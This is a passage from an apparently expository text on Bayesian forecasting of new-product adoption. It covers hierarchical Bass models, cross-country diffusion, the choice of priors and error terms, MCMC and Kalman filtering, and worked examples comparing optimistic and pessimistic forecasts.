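The speeds may also be less alike than they appear. Hoffreumon and Labhard describe them as roughly the same across technologies, and the individual intervals overlap widely. But the posterior standard deviation is 0.38 for every household technology and 0.37 or 0.38 for every country, probably because the data determine only the sum of the technology and country effects. Adding 0.1 to all the technologies and subtracting 0.1 from all the countries leaves the fit unchanged. This shared uncertainty widens every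 interval but doesn't make the differences between technologies less certain. Internet banking and e-commerce between individuals differ by 0.65, which is large compared with the 0.3 to 0.7 that Hoffreumon and Labhard quote as typical for durable goods.

Even the pooled speed parameter leaves a wide range of adoption times for a new technology. Across the eight household technologies, the speed effects have a standard deviation of 0.22. If the average speed were 0.4, a new technology that was one standard deviation slower would take 24 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling on an ordinary logistic curve, and one that was one standard deviation faster would take seven.

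### Forecast tests and the check on the priors

Hoffreumon and Labhard tested whole forecast distributions. For each observed share, they calculated the probability that the forecast had given to that value or a lower one. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that the forecasts were too low, and a cluster in the middle means that they were too wide.

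In the first test, they hid the last one to five years of each series. Forecasts were better at shorter horizons. Too many observations fell near the top of the forecast distribution, so adoption grew faster than predicted. Estimating household and business technologies together reduced this bias considerably but did not remove it.

The second test removed all data on one technology, forecast its first year, then added its data year by year and forecast one year ahead each time. With no data on the technology, the forecasts were too wide for household technologies and too high for business ones. With one to four years of data they were close to ideal, and after that the bias towards slow growth started to appear. This is good evidence that the model forecasts well one year ahead from a short series, but not that it estimates the ceiling well. The tests also did not compare the model with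 any other method.

Hoffreumon and Labhard say in their abstract that the results are robust to alternative priors, but they support this only informally. They report trying several priors and reaching essentially the same conclusions, sometimes with longer computing times. They don't list the alternatives, and they explain in a footnote that they mostly changed the model and the priors together, leaving a systematic analysis for a later version. After their forecast tests, they also suspected that the priors on speed were too tight.

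The published priors count against that suspicion. The half-normal prior on the spread of the speeds has a scale of 5, more than 20 times the spread among the household technologies, so loosening it further should change little. The pull towards the average more likely comes from the technologies themselves, or the slow forecasts may come from the shape of the curve.

The prior on the concentration parameter deserves more scrutiny. Hoffreumon and Labhard chose it to avoid assuming too precise a model, but it gives values above 10 a probability of only 3%. At a concentration of 10, survey figures near 50% adoption scatter around the curve by about 15 percentage points. Suppose a country's figures really scatter by 3 points. With 111 observations, the average per country in the household data, the likelihood alone would put the concentration at about 280. With the prior included, the most probable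 value is about 50, which corresponds to a scatter of 7 points. This could be one reason some of the forecasts were too wide.

### Adopters in neighbouring countries

A hierarchical model connects countries through a shared distribution of parameters. Another approach lets adoption in one country affect adoption in another, because someone in Belgium may buy a product after seeing it in the Netherlands. Van Everdingen and Aghina (2003) built such a model in *Forecasting the international diffusion of innovations* for Internet access and mobile phones in the 15 countries then in the European Union. They used more than 44,000 household interviews from 1999, which asked when the household first had each technology.

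Each country has its own Bass curve, but people respond to adopters abroad as well as at home. A mixing parameter sets the strength of foreign influence, from 0, where borders don't matter, to 1, where each country is isolated. The priors for p, q and the mixing parameter came from earlier diffusion studies. For the ceiling on Internet access, van Everdingen and Aghina used the share of households above the European poverty line, which ranged from 44% in Portugal to 88% in Luxembourg. Each year a Kalman filter, a procedure for updating estimates one observation at a time, compared the forecast with the new figure and adjusted the parameters. The adjustment is larger when the earlier estimates are uncertain and smaller when the new figure is noisy.

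The table compares the average percentage errors with those from a Bass curve fitted separately to each country by least squares.

| Forecast | Full model | Full model, countries isolated | Separate Bass curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, one year ahead | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Internet access, three years ahead | 12% | 16% | 39% |
| Mobile phones, one year ahead | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| Mobile phones, three years ahead | 23% | 25% | 32% |

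Most of the gain remains when the model isolates the countries, so it comes from the priors and yearly updating. Influence between countries adds a few points at most. Errors for Internet access were lowest with the mixing parameter at 0.7 and rose sharply at 0, which treats the European Union as a single market.

The 68% intervals were too wide. They contained the actual value in 161 of 172 one-year-ahead forecasts, a miss rate of 6%, when a correct 68% interval should miss about a third of the time. Van Everdingen and Aghina nevertheless consider the intervals a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty.

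They also call the results robust to the starting values, which is true for the ceiling and p. Raising or lowering the starting value of either by 25% changed the average error for Internet access three years ahead by less than half a percentage point from its usual 17.6%. The same changes to q raised the error to 40% and 43%. The final estimates of q differed widely between countries. In Sweden the estimate rose from 0.82 to 1.25 over five years, and in Luxembourg it fell from 1.10 to 0.80.

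*Forecasting cross-population innovation diffusion* (Van Everdingen, Aghina and Fok, 2005) is a later version of this work. Its forecasts also beat those of an earlier mixing model by Putsis and colleagues, in which the parameters stay constant over time.

*Investigating Cross-Country Influence Dynamics in New Product Diffusions* (Hartman, Mallick and colleagues, 2012) combined the two approaches for seven consumer durables in 31 countries over three decades. Its hierarchical Bass model has parameters that depend on each country's characteristics, and it includes two kinds of influence from abroad. One is word of mouth, which depends on how many people in other countries own the product. The other is imitation of richer countries' consumption, whether or not the product has spread there. Including word of mouth improved prediction by 58%, imitation of richer countries by 40%, and both together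 by 69%. Trade and tourism described the closeness of two countries better than distance or cultural similarity did.

These gains are much larger than the few points in van Everdingen and Aghina's comparison. The two studies differ in products, countries, period and measure of error, so they don't settle how much forecasts improve when a model includes influence from abroad.

### Films and albums

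Film studios and record companies launch many products of the same kind, so a hierarchical model has many examples to learn from. Neelamegham and Chintagunta (1999), in *A Bayesian Model to Forecast New Product Performance*, predicted the number of viewers in a film's first week in its home market and several foreign ones. Their model treats viewer numbers as Poisson, with a mean that depends on the number of screens, the distribution strategy, the genre and whether the film has stars. The effect of each factor varies between countries around a common average.

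This allows forecasts at several stages. Before any release, the forecast uses a database of earlier films. After the domestic release, the forecaster adds the film's domestic results and revises the forecasts for other countries. On films left out of the estimation, the version that combined all the sources had the lowest errors and beat the existing marketing models. The number of screens had the most influence in every country. Distributors book screens partly according to how well they expect a film to do, so some of the model's accuracy probably comes from their judgement.

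Neelamegham and Chintagunta's model covers only the first week and has no adoption curve, so they combined it with the industry's rules of thumb to forecast total box office.

Lee, Boatwright and Kamakura (2003) model the whole curve for music albums in *A Bayesian Model for Prelaunch Sales Forecasting of Recorded Music*. Record companies release several hundred albums a month, too many to study each one separately. Lee and colleagues used a logistic curve and related its parameters to what a company knows about an album before launch. The prior for the speed, the effects of marketing and the market potential m comes from weekly sales of earlier albums. The forecaster then revises the forecast every week after release.

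Lee and colleagues therefore pool m, the parameter to which Hoffreumon and Labhard gave a vague prior. They have much better grounds for pooling, since albums are similar products with complete sales histories, and a company can observe hundreds of them within two years. But their data consist of albums that reached the Billboard Top 200 in 1994 and 1995. Most releases never reach it, so the prior for m is too high for an album that may not chart.

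In *Using Advance Purchase Orders to Forecast New Product Sales*, Moe and Fader (2002) divided album buyers into innovators, who order in advance, and followers, who wait for the mass market. Each group has its own distribution of purchase times, and the mixture can produce an immediate decline in sales as well as a slow build-up. Advance orders provide data on an album before its release, when the model would otherwise have only the average of earlier albums.

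Newer models for short-lived products allow more flexible curves than the Bass formula. *Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts* cites a 2023 model by Lei and colleagues that takes a Bayesian functional approach, treating the life-cycle curve itself as the unknown and forecasting it from product attributes and promotion. A more flexible curve depends even more on data from earlier products, because a few weeks of sales cannot reveal the shape of the rest. The approach therefore suits firms with many past launches better than a firm with four analogues.

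### When the new product does not belong to the group

Every hierarchical forecast assumes that the new product is drawn from the same distribution as the others. Statisticians call such products exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster knows nothing beforehand that would distinguish them. Even when this assumption is true, the forecast can be poor if the group is small.

Four products give very little information about the spread τ. In the electronics example, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.04 to 1.0. As τ rises across that interval, the weight on the new product's early sales rises from less than 1% to 80%, and the estimate of q rises from 0.36 to 0.54. The forecast then depends on the third level of the model, the prior on the group, which forecasters often leave vague because it seems remote from the data. A wider collection of products can help to set this prior. The 32 durables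 had a standard deviation of 0.60 for ln q, so a τ much above 0.60 would be implausible for electronics products alone.

How precisely the model learns the prior for a new case depends mainly on the number of groups at the level where that case enters. Hoffreumon and Labhard have thousands of observations, but they estimate the distribution for a new household technology from only eight technologies. With eight technologies, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from about 0.7 to 2 times the estimate, and with their five business technologies it runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times. Their thirty countries give a narrower interval for the standard deviation between countries, about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate, but this helps only with a new country.

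If the new product truly differs from the group, shrinkage pulls its estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster uses the four electronics products as the group for a technology whose own sales put q at 1.25, the final figure for Internet access in Sweden, with a standard error of 0.3 for ln q. With τ at 0.23, the model gives a q of 0.57, less than half the estimate from the product's own sales. That estimate is more than five standard deviations from the group's average, but under a normal distribution the pull keeps growing with distance.

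A group distribution with heavier tails pulls such a product less strongly toward the group. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the most probable q is about 0.90, because a distant value is no longer nearly impossible and the pull weakens with distance. The heavier tails also widen the forecast before launch, when the forecaster can't yet tell whether the product is unusual.

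If the forecaster knows in advance which characteristic makes a product differ, the group average can depend on it. With the incubation-time regression from the last section, a product launched after 20 years of incubation would start with a p about one-ninth that of a product with the durables' average incubation time. Lee and colleagues use album characteristics in the same way. Hoffreumon and Labhard's model does not include product characteristics, so a payment app and a teleconferencing service would start with the same expected speed.

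## Combining the prior with a short series

Suppose a forecaster's prior for q is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The new product's first few years of sales give an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30. To combine the two, the forecaster weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 100 and the sales estimate has 11.1, so the posterior mean is

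(100 × 0.38 + 11.1 × 0.60) / (100 + 11.1) = 0.40

The precisions of the prior and the sales estimate add to 111.1, so the posterior standard deviation is 1/√111.1, or 0.095. The sales data moved the estimate of q by only 0.02. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.30, the prior and the sales data would have equal weight, and the posterior would have a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Shrinkage in a hierarchical model uses the same calculation, with the group's average and spread as the prior.

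Early sales determine p·m more precisely than p or m alone, so in the posterior a larger m goes with a smaller p. Suppose first-year sales fix p·m to within 5%, and the priors for ln p and ln m are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the update, m is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.6, and the correlation between ln p and ln m is −0.99. If the prior for ln p had a standard deviation of 0.2, m would be uncertain by a factor of only 1.2. Knowledge about p therefore also reduces the uncertainty in m, but an error in the prior for p carries over to m.

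### The scatter of sales around the curve

The standard error of 0.30 for the sales estimate depends on the likelihood's assumption about how far yearly sales scatter around the curve. If the forecaster assumes a third of the true scatter, the standard error shrinks to 0.10 and the posterior for q becomes 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The sales estimate then gets half the weight in the posterior, but its real error is still 0.30, so the real error of the result is about 0.16, more than twice the stated one. An error term that is too small makes the forecast follow the noise in the early figures and makes its interval too narrow.

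The invented example of two markets shows how much can depend on this assumption. The prior probability of the large market was 0.6. First-year sales were 3,200, while expected sales were 3,000 in the small market and 4,000 in the large one.

| Assumed scatter of first-year sales | Posterior probability of the large market |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1,000 | 0.53 |
| Normal, standard deviation 500 | 0.31 |
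| Negative binomial, standard deviation about 17% of expected sales | 0.41 |
| Poisson | about 1 in 10³⁴ |

The Poisson distribution allows so little scatter that one year of sales puts virtually all the probability on the small market. Both curves miss the sales figure by many times what chance would allow, but the small-market curve misses by less. The negative binomial distribution, also used for counts, has an extra parameter that widens the scatter. The epidemiological paper *Noise Is Not Error* uses it in place of the Poisson to allow for missed cases and reporting delays in Ebola counts. Here, the negative binomial gives the large market a higher probability than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 does, because its scatter grows with expected sales.

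Researchers have twice found that the usual methods for fitting the Bass model understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Schmittlein and Mahajan introduced maximum likelihood to the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* (1982). Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, pointed out that this likelihood covers only sampling error and ignores influences such as missing marketing variables, so it seriously understates the standard errors. They added a general error term. Boswijk and Franses (2002), in *The Econometrics Of The Bass Diffusion Model*, found in simulations that this method also often seriously overstates precision. They proposed an error whose variance changes along the curve, because the cumulative total is least uncertain near the start and near the ceiling.

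### Yearly sales or cumulative totals

A forecaster can fit the curve to yearly sales or to the running total. The running total looks smoother, but each year's error stays in every later total, so the errors in the totals are strongly correlated, while least squares treats them as independent. If yearly errors are independent and have the same variance, the errors in the fourth and fifth totals have a correlation of 0.89.

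Suppose a product sells at a steady rate, and yearly sales scatter around it with a standard deviation of 500. After five years, the average of the yearly figures has a standard error of 224. A straight line through the origin, fitted to the five cumulative totals, estimates the rate almost as well, with a true standard error of 235. But least squares typically gives a standard error of about 56, a quarter of the true one, because it ignores the correlations between the errors in the totals. If the likelihood includes these correlations, the totals give exactly the same posterior as the yearly sales.

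Fitting a model to cumulative counts can make its uncertainty intervals much too narrow. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels and fitted a deterministic model to weekly cases and to cumulative cases. Both fits gave about the right transmission rate on average, but with cumulative cases the 99% intervals contained the true rate only about 25% of the time. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reviewed published estimates and found the median interval about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts, although those 11 models came from only five publications. Langrené and colleagues describe nonlinear least squares for the Bass model as a fit to cumulative adoption, so product forecasts made this way run the same risk.

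Surveys that report the share of people using a technology also measure a cumulative quantity. Hoffreumon and Labhard modelled such shares with a beta distribution, which makes the scatter around the curve smaller near 0 and 100%. If the scatter is 3 percentage points at 50% adoption, it is 0.8 points at 2%. The beta distribution does not account for correlation between years, though. Separate surveys have separate sampling errors, but if adoption has really moved ahead of the curve, it will probably still be ahead next year.

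### Errors that persist

How a deviation affects later sales depends on its cause. If a promotion brings purchases forward, next year's sales will be lower and the total will return to the curve. If it wins buyers who would otherwise have come much later, they will influence others. In curve A, 500 extra adopters at the end of year 1 grow to about 1,600 by the end of year 7. According to King and colleagues, forecast intervals widen too slowly with the horizon when models omit such chance events. *Estimation of Innovation Diffusion Models with Application to a Consumer Durable* includes them by treating adoption as a birth process, in which each adoption changes the rate of the next. Its estimates were better than those from a deterministic curve with simple errors added.

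A simpler remedy is to let part of each year's error carry over to the next. Kuo, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Bayes Inference for Technological Substitution Data with Data-based Transformation*, estimated that 90% of the error carried over each year in American colour television data. With errors that persistent, five yearly figures give about as precise an estimate of the curve's overall level as 1.2 independent figures would.

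A short series is too little data to estimate how large or persistent the errors are. A curve with three parameters can pass exactly through three years of sales, leaving no gaps from which to estimate the scatter, which is why Lilien and colleagues ask for at least four observations. A Bayesian forecaster can use fewer, but then needs a prior for the error as well. That prior can come from earlier products, whose complete histories show how far yearly sales strayed from the fitted curve. An error term set this way also covers misfit in the curve itself.

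### Scales and flat priors

The wide normal prior in the first example, with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30, gives a 10% probability to a negative q. Working with ln q avoids this but changes the answer slightly. If the forecaster converts the original prior and sales estimate to logarithms, using their relative errors, the posterior estimate of q is 0.42 instead of 0.40.

Li and Terui (2016), in *Social Media and the Diffusion of an Information Technology Product*, used ln m and the log odds of p and q. Log odds keep a parameter between 0 and 1, which suits a share, but q is a rate and can exceed 1. Van Everdingen and Aghina, for example, estimated q at 1.25 a year for Internet access in Sweden. Rates also depend on the unit of time, so a forecaster must divide the rates in a prior from yearly histories by four before applying them to quarterly sales.

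Quarterly estimates of p and q can look misleadingly small beside annual ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fits a Bass curve to an early quarterly series and reports a p of 0.0005 and a q of 0.046. Those are about 0.002 and 0.19 a year, close to the averages of 0.0015 and 0.24 for the 32 durables. The curve's forecasts for later quarters were wrong by 47% on average, against 16% for a model of households' decisions. A prior for p and q taken from the durables would hardly have changed the curve, so it would not have fixed the forecasts.

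A flat prior gives equal probability to equal intervals of a parameter. Forecasters often choose one to be neutral, but a prior that is flat for one version of a parameter is generally not flat for another. If p has density π(p), then ln p has density p·π(p), so a flat prior on p puts more weight on large values of ln p. For example, if p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, the probability that it is below 0.0015, the average for durables, is 1.5%. If the prior is instead flat on ln p, with p between 0.00001 and 0.1, that probability is 54%.

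The choice of prior matters most for m, the eventual number of adopters, because early sales barely constrain it. If 10,000 households out of a million have adopted, m lies between 10,000 and one million. A flat prior on m over that range has a median of 505,000, while a flat prior on ln m has a median of 100,000. Forecasts of the eventual market would differ by a factor of up to five, even though both priors look neutral.

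A wider prior isn't necessarily vaguer. A forecaster can express the adoption ceiling m as a share of the population and put a normal prior on its log odds, centred on a share of 50%. With a standard deviation of 5, this prior puts 56% of the probability on a ceiling below 5% or above 95%. A standard deviation of about 1.4, which Hoffreumon and Labhard's prior implies, spreads the probability fairly evenly between 0% and 100%.

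Kuo and colleagues faced the same issue with ρ, the share of error carried over from one period to the next. They gave ρ a flat prior between −1 and 1, but their algorithm worked with ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], which can take any value. They therefore multiplied the density by the derivative of ρ with respect to the new quantity. Without this correction, the calculation would have used a prior proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which rises sharply near −1 and 1.

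### Computing the posterior and the forecast

Precision weighting gives exact answers only for normal distributions and linear models. For a Bass curve, the forecaster computes the posterior numerically.

1. Simulate from the prior. Draw a thousand sets of p, q and m, plot the curves, and look at first-year sales, the peak year and the eventual market. If many of the curves are absurd, change the prior before using the sales data.
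2. For three or four unknowns, use a grid. Take 100 values each of ln p, ln q and ln m, which makes a million combinations. Multiply prior by likelihood at each one and divide by the total. Then draw combinations at random in proportion to the results.
3. For more unknowns, use Markov chain Monte Carlo. Start from one combination and propose a nearby one. If the product of prior and likelihood is higher there, move. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay. Repeat thousands of times. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.
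4. Run at least four chains from widely separated starting points, discard the early steps, and check that the chains agree.
5. For each posterior draw, simulate the future one year at a time. Draw that year's error, add the resulting adopters to the total, and use the new total to compute the next year.
6. Simulate past sales from the posterior draws as well, and compare them with the actual series.

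A grid fails for hierarchical models because each added unknown multiplies the number of combinations. With hundreds of unknowns, the analyst instead represents the posterior by a few thousand sampled combinations, as *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains for a model of hard-drive failures.

Step 4 matters because the posterior of a short series is usually a long, narrow ridge. In the example with a correlation of −0.99 between ln p and ln m, the ridge is about 14 times as long as it is wide. A chain that proposes steps in all directions must take steps about as small as the ridge's width. Because it moves along the ridge in a random walk, it needs roughly 14², or 200, steps for each independent draw. A run of 2,000 steps provides only about ten independent draws, and the chain may have covered only the part of the ridge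 where m is small.

A common check is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws the chains are equivalent to. Neither check helps much if all the chains start in the same place. Kuo and colleagues started theirs from random points around the best-fitting values, which is reasonable for 30 years of data but risky on a ridge. A better solution is to sample ln(p·m) and ln m instead of ln p and ln m. This reduces the correlation in the example from −0.99 to 0.07, and ordinary steps work well.

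Step 5 simulates each year because the Bass formula contains the square of the cumulative total, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. In *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, Franses (2003) shows that some regression versions of the model give biased forecasts more than one year ahead, and recommends simulation. For curve A, using the average total in the formula biases the forecast by about one unit a year if the total is uncertain by 500, but by 380 units if it is uncertain by 10,000.

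For step 6, King and colleagues compared the correlation between successive weeks in real and simulated Ebola epidemics. In Guinea and Liberia, real cases changed more smoothly from week to week than in almost all the simulations, a sign that the model was wrong. Three or four yearly figures are rarely enough to show that a model is wrong in this way, so a good match with them is weak evidence for the curve.

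### Updating every year and letting parameters drift

If the parameters are constant, updating year by year gives the same posterior as analysing all the years together. The update can use data other than sales. *Extending Bass for Improved New Product Forecasting at Intel* describes a Bayesian extension of the Bass model that also uses leading indicators of demand, and reports lower forecast errors and significant cost savings.

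If the model assumes constant parameters, each new year of data gets less weight than the one before. Suppose q has a prior mean of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each year gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.15. The first year's estimate gets a weight of 31% in that year's update, and the tenth year's gets 8%. If the true q were 0.40 for those ten years and then fell to 0.30, the posterior mean would still be about 0.38 three years later.

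Bayesian filtering allows for such changes by assuming that the parameters move a little each year. A Kalman filter for q alone works in two steps. It first adds the variance of a year's drift, W, to the variance of the current estimate, P. It then moves the estimate towards the new figure by a fraction

K = (P + W) / (P + W + R)

where R is the variance of the new figure's error. If q drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 a year, K settles at 0.28 instead of shrinking towards zero. After the fall from 0.40 to 0.30, the filtered estimate would reach 0.34 in three years. The price is a noisier estimate when q is in fact constant. Its error would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 after ten years, against 0.04 for the constant-parameter estimate.

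The Bass equation is not linear in its parameters, so a standard Kalman filter can give very inaccurate estimates. Langrené and colleagues explain that diffusion researchers usually replace the curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Van Everdingen and Aghina used a version of the filter that tracks the number of adopters together with the parameters. Between observations, it steps the diffusion equation forward in time, so the equation does not need an exact solution. They also let the adoption ceiling change over time, because they doubted that anyone could correctly assess a technology's long-term usefulness at the outset.

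A Kalman filter describes the uncertainty with a mean and a variance, which fit a long, curved ridge poorly. *Particle filtering*, a chapter in a textbook on Bayesian econometrics, presents an alternative that updates a large set of weighted parameter combinations. The example with two markets was a particle filter with only two combinations. With thousands of combinations, repeated updating eventually leaves nearly all the weight on a few of them. The forecaster then draws a new set in proportion to the weights and changes each combination slightly.

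Letting the parameters drift helps when the market changes, for instance when the price falls or a new use raises m, and there are enough data that the constant-parameter posterior responds too slowly to new sales. It makes little difference in the first two or three years, because the estimate is still uncertain enough to respond. A changing estimate does not prove that the parameter has changed. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that least-squares estimates drift even when the simulated parameters are constant.

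Drift also makes long forecasts less certain, because the parameters may keep changing. If q drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 a year, this adds a standard deviation of 0.16 over ten years. For forecasts one year ahead, a model with persistent errors may do as well as one with drift. Franses found that adding persistent errors substantially improved one-year-ahead forecasts on the twelve series of Van den Bulte and Lilien.

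Li and Terui tied the drift to observable causes by letting m, p and q for the first iPhone depend on the previous quarter's comments in an online forum, counted by sentiment and by topic. The version with both kinds of counts forecast best, but it has seven explanatory terms for each of the three parameters, or 21 coefficients. They estimated these from four quarters of sales and tested the forecasts on two. Four sales figures can't determine 21 coefficients, so the priors must have supplied most of the information.

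### A transformed S-curve

A forecaster who doubts the Bass formula can let the data help choose the shape of the curve. Kuo and colleagues modelled substitution, in which a new technology replaces an old one, using the new technology's share of all users, F. They started from four standard S-curves. For the logistic curve, they applied a Box–Cox transformation to the odds, F/(1 − F), which raises them to a power λ and rescales the result. They then assumed that the transformed odds follow a straight line in time, with persistent errors. When λ is zero, this gives the ordinary logistic curve.

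The model's five unknowns are the line's intercept and slope, the size and persistence of the errors, and λ. Kuo and colleagues estimated them with a Gibbs sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. Persistence and λ have no standard distribution to draw from, so Kuo and colleagues used the propose-and-accept rule from step 3 for these two.

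They forecast one year ahead, adding each actual figure before making the next forecast. The forecasts covered 1966 to 1985 for colour television and 1977 to 1984 for electronic telephone switching. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points. The classical method uses only the best-fitting value of each unknown. The last row is a benchmark, calculated from the same data, that assumes the share will rise as much as it did the year before.

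| Starting curve | Television, Bayesian | Television, classical | Telephone, Bayesian | Telephone, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Normal | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Weibull | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Gompertz | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Same rise as last year | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The Bayesian forecasts were better in every case except the Weibull curve for television. For telephone switching, the classical forecasts were worse than even the simple benchmark. Because the priors were nearly flat, the gain came from averaging over the plausible values of λ and the other unknowns rather than from outside knowledge. This averaging matters more for the shorter telephone series.

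All 20 television figures fell inside the 95% intervals, which would happen about a third of the time if the intervals were exactly right. Even the first forecast for each technology used ten years of data, and Kuo and colleagues note that the parameters are hard to estimate from fewer years. Their model also has no market-size parameter m. It assumes that the new technology will eventually replace the old one completely, which suits colour television better than a product with an unknown market.

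### A curve that only has to rise

Pammer, Fong and Arnold (2000), in *Forecasting the Penetration of a New Product*, used no formula for the adoption curve. They assumed only that penetration, the share of the market that has the product, never falls, though further constraints on the curve's shape can be added. The prior comes from an existing product, managers' judgement, or both. In their example, they used information from black-and-white television to forecast colour television, and computed the forecasts with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

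Requiring that the curve never falls is easy to defend for first purchases, and it can correct small errors in the data. In Kuo and colleagues' figures, colour television's share slipped from 83.03% in 1980 to 82.92% in 1981. Fitting a non-decreasing curve would attribute this dip to noise. The constraint also rules out the oscillating curves seen in some draws from the obstetricians' prior.

The constraint that penetration never falls adds very little information about the future. If penetration is 5% after three years, it could be anywhere from 5% to 100% in year ten. In a Bass curve, early sales affect the forecast for year ten because the same p, q and m apply in every year. Without a formula, that connection has to come from the prior, for example from an assumption that colour television will follow the black-and-white curve at a faster or slower pace. This approach avoids choosing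 the wrong formula but depends more on the choice of the older product or on the managers' judgement.

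## How far the choice of prior decides the forecast

Two forecasters who see the same three years of sales can still disagree about the eventual market almost as much as they did before launch. Curves A and B, the two markets with the same start, show how the disagreement changes each year. Suppose sales follow curve A exactly, so m is 100,000. An optimist starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of curve B, where m is 200,000, and a pessimist starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of curve A. Both assume that yearly sales scatter around the curve by about 10%.

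### Updating the odds of curve A against curve B

With two candidates, Bayes' rule takes a short form. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sales are under A than under B. If the scatter is 10% on a logarithmic scale, one year of sales lying exactly on curve A contributes a ratio of

exp(d² / (2 × 0.1²)), where d = ln(B's sales / A's sales)

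First-year sales are 3,000 on both curves, so d is zero and the ratio is 1. In year 2 the curves give 4,016 and 4,078, and the ratio is 1.01. In year 3 they give 5,268 and 5,488, so d is 0.041 and the ratio is 1.09. The product of the three ratios favours curve A by only 1.1 to 1.

The optimist's odds for B fall from 3:1 to 2.7:1 (3/1.1), a probability of 0.73. The expected market potential is therefore 0.27 × 100,000 + 0.73 × 200,000, or about 173,000. The pessimist's odds for A rise to 3.3:1, which gives an expected potential of about 123,000.

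| Years of sales | Odds for A from the sales alone | Expected m, optimist | Expected m, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 175,000 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 to 1 | 173,000 | 123,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 1 | 166,000 | 118,000 |
| 5 | 3.9 to 1 | 144,000 | 108,000 |
| 6 | 41 to 1 | 107,000 | 101,000 |

After three years of sales, each forecaster's estimate has moved by less than 2,000 adopters, and the estimates are still 50,000 apart. They converge in years 5 and 6, shortly before sales peak in year 8. These results depend heavily on the assumed scatter. If it is 20% instead of 10%, five years of sales favour A by only 1.4 to 1.

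### How much data a prior is worth

The Fisher information, used earlier to find the smallest possible error in m, also puts a prior and a sales series on the same scale. A normal prior on ln m with a standard deviation of 0.5 says that m is probably within a factor of 2.7 of its central value. Its information about ln m is 1/0.5², or 4. The first K adoptions carry information of about K³/(3m²) about ln m. Setting the two equal gives

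K = (12m²)^(1/3)

When m is one million, K is about 22,900, so this fairly modest prior carries as much information as the data from the first 22,900 adopters. When a product spreads almost entirely by imitation, it does not reach that many adopters until about 73% of the time to the peak has passed. K grows only with the cube root of the prior's information, so halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 quadruples the information but raises K only to about 36,000.

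This exchange rate overstates how informative the data are, because it assumes that the only error is the random timing of purchases, that the forecaster sees the moment of each purchase, and that q and p·m are known. Under those assumptions, a prior of the same width carries as much information as about 4,900 adopters in a market of 100,000, a number that curve A passes in its second year. Real series are much less informative. The next table shows the posterior standard deviation of ln m, which starts at 0.50, for yearly totals with 10% scatter. In the last column, the forecaster also has to estimate p·m and q, with a prior standard deviation of 0.3 on ln q.

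| Years of sales on curve A | Posterior SD of ln m, with q and p·m known | Posterior SD of ln m, with q and p·m estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

When all the parameters are estimated, the prior carries about 23 times as much information about m as three years of sales do. Even after six years, it supplies slightly more than half of the information.

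### Next year's sales and the eventual market

The optimist and the pessimist disagree much less about the near future. After three years, they forecast 7,140 and 6,860 sales for year 4, a difference of 4%. The difference is 26% for year 8 and 49% for year 10. A firm planning next year's stock could use either forecast.

Before launch, the forecast date of the peak depends only on the priors on p and q. Once sales arrive, the prior on m affects the date too, because a larger m then requires a smaller p to fit the same sales, which delays the peak. The table shows what happens after three years on curve A when a forecaster moves the centre of one prior up by one standard deviation and leaves the other centred on the true value.

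| Forecast after three years | Both priors centred on the truth | Prior for m centred 65% too high | Prior for q centred 35% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in year 4 | 6,730 | 3% higher | 5% higher |
| Year of peak sales | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Sales in the peak year | 11,050 | 48% higher | 2% higher |
| Eventual market | 100,000 | 63% higher | 8% lower |

Almost all of an error in the prior for m carries over into the forecast of the eventual market, 63 points out of 65. About two thirds of an error in the prior for q disappears, because q can be estimated from the growth of early sales. The forecaster should therefore put most of the effort into the prior for m. In their survey, Langrené and colleagues write the Bayesian update of the Bass model with a prior on p and q only, leaving out m, whose prior matters most.

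### Published studies of sensitivity to the prior

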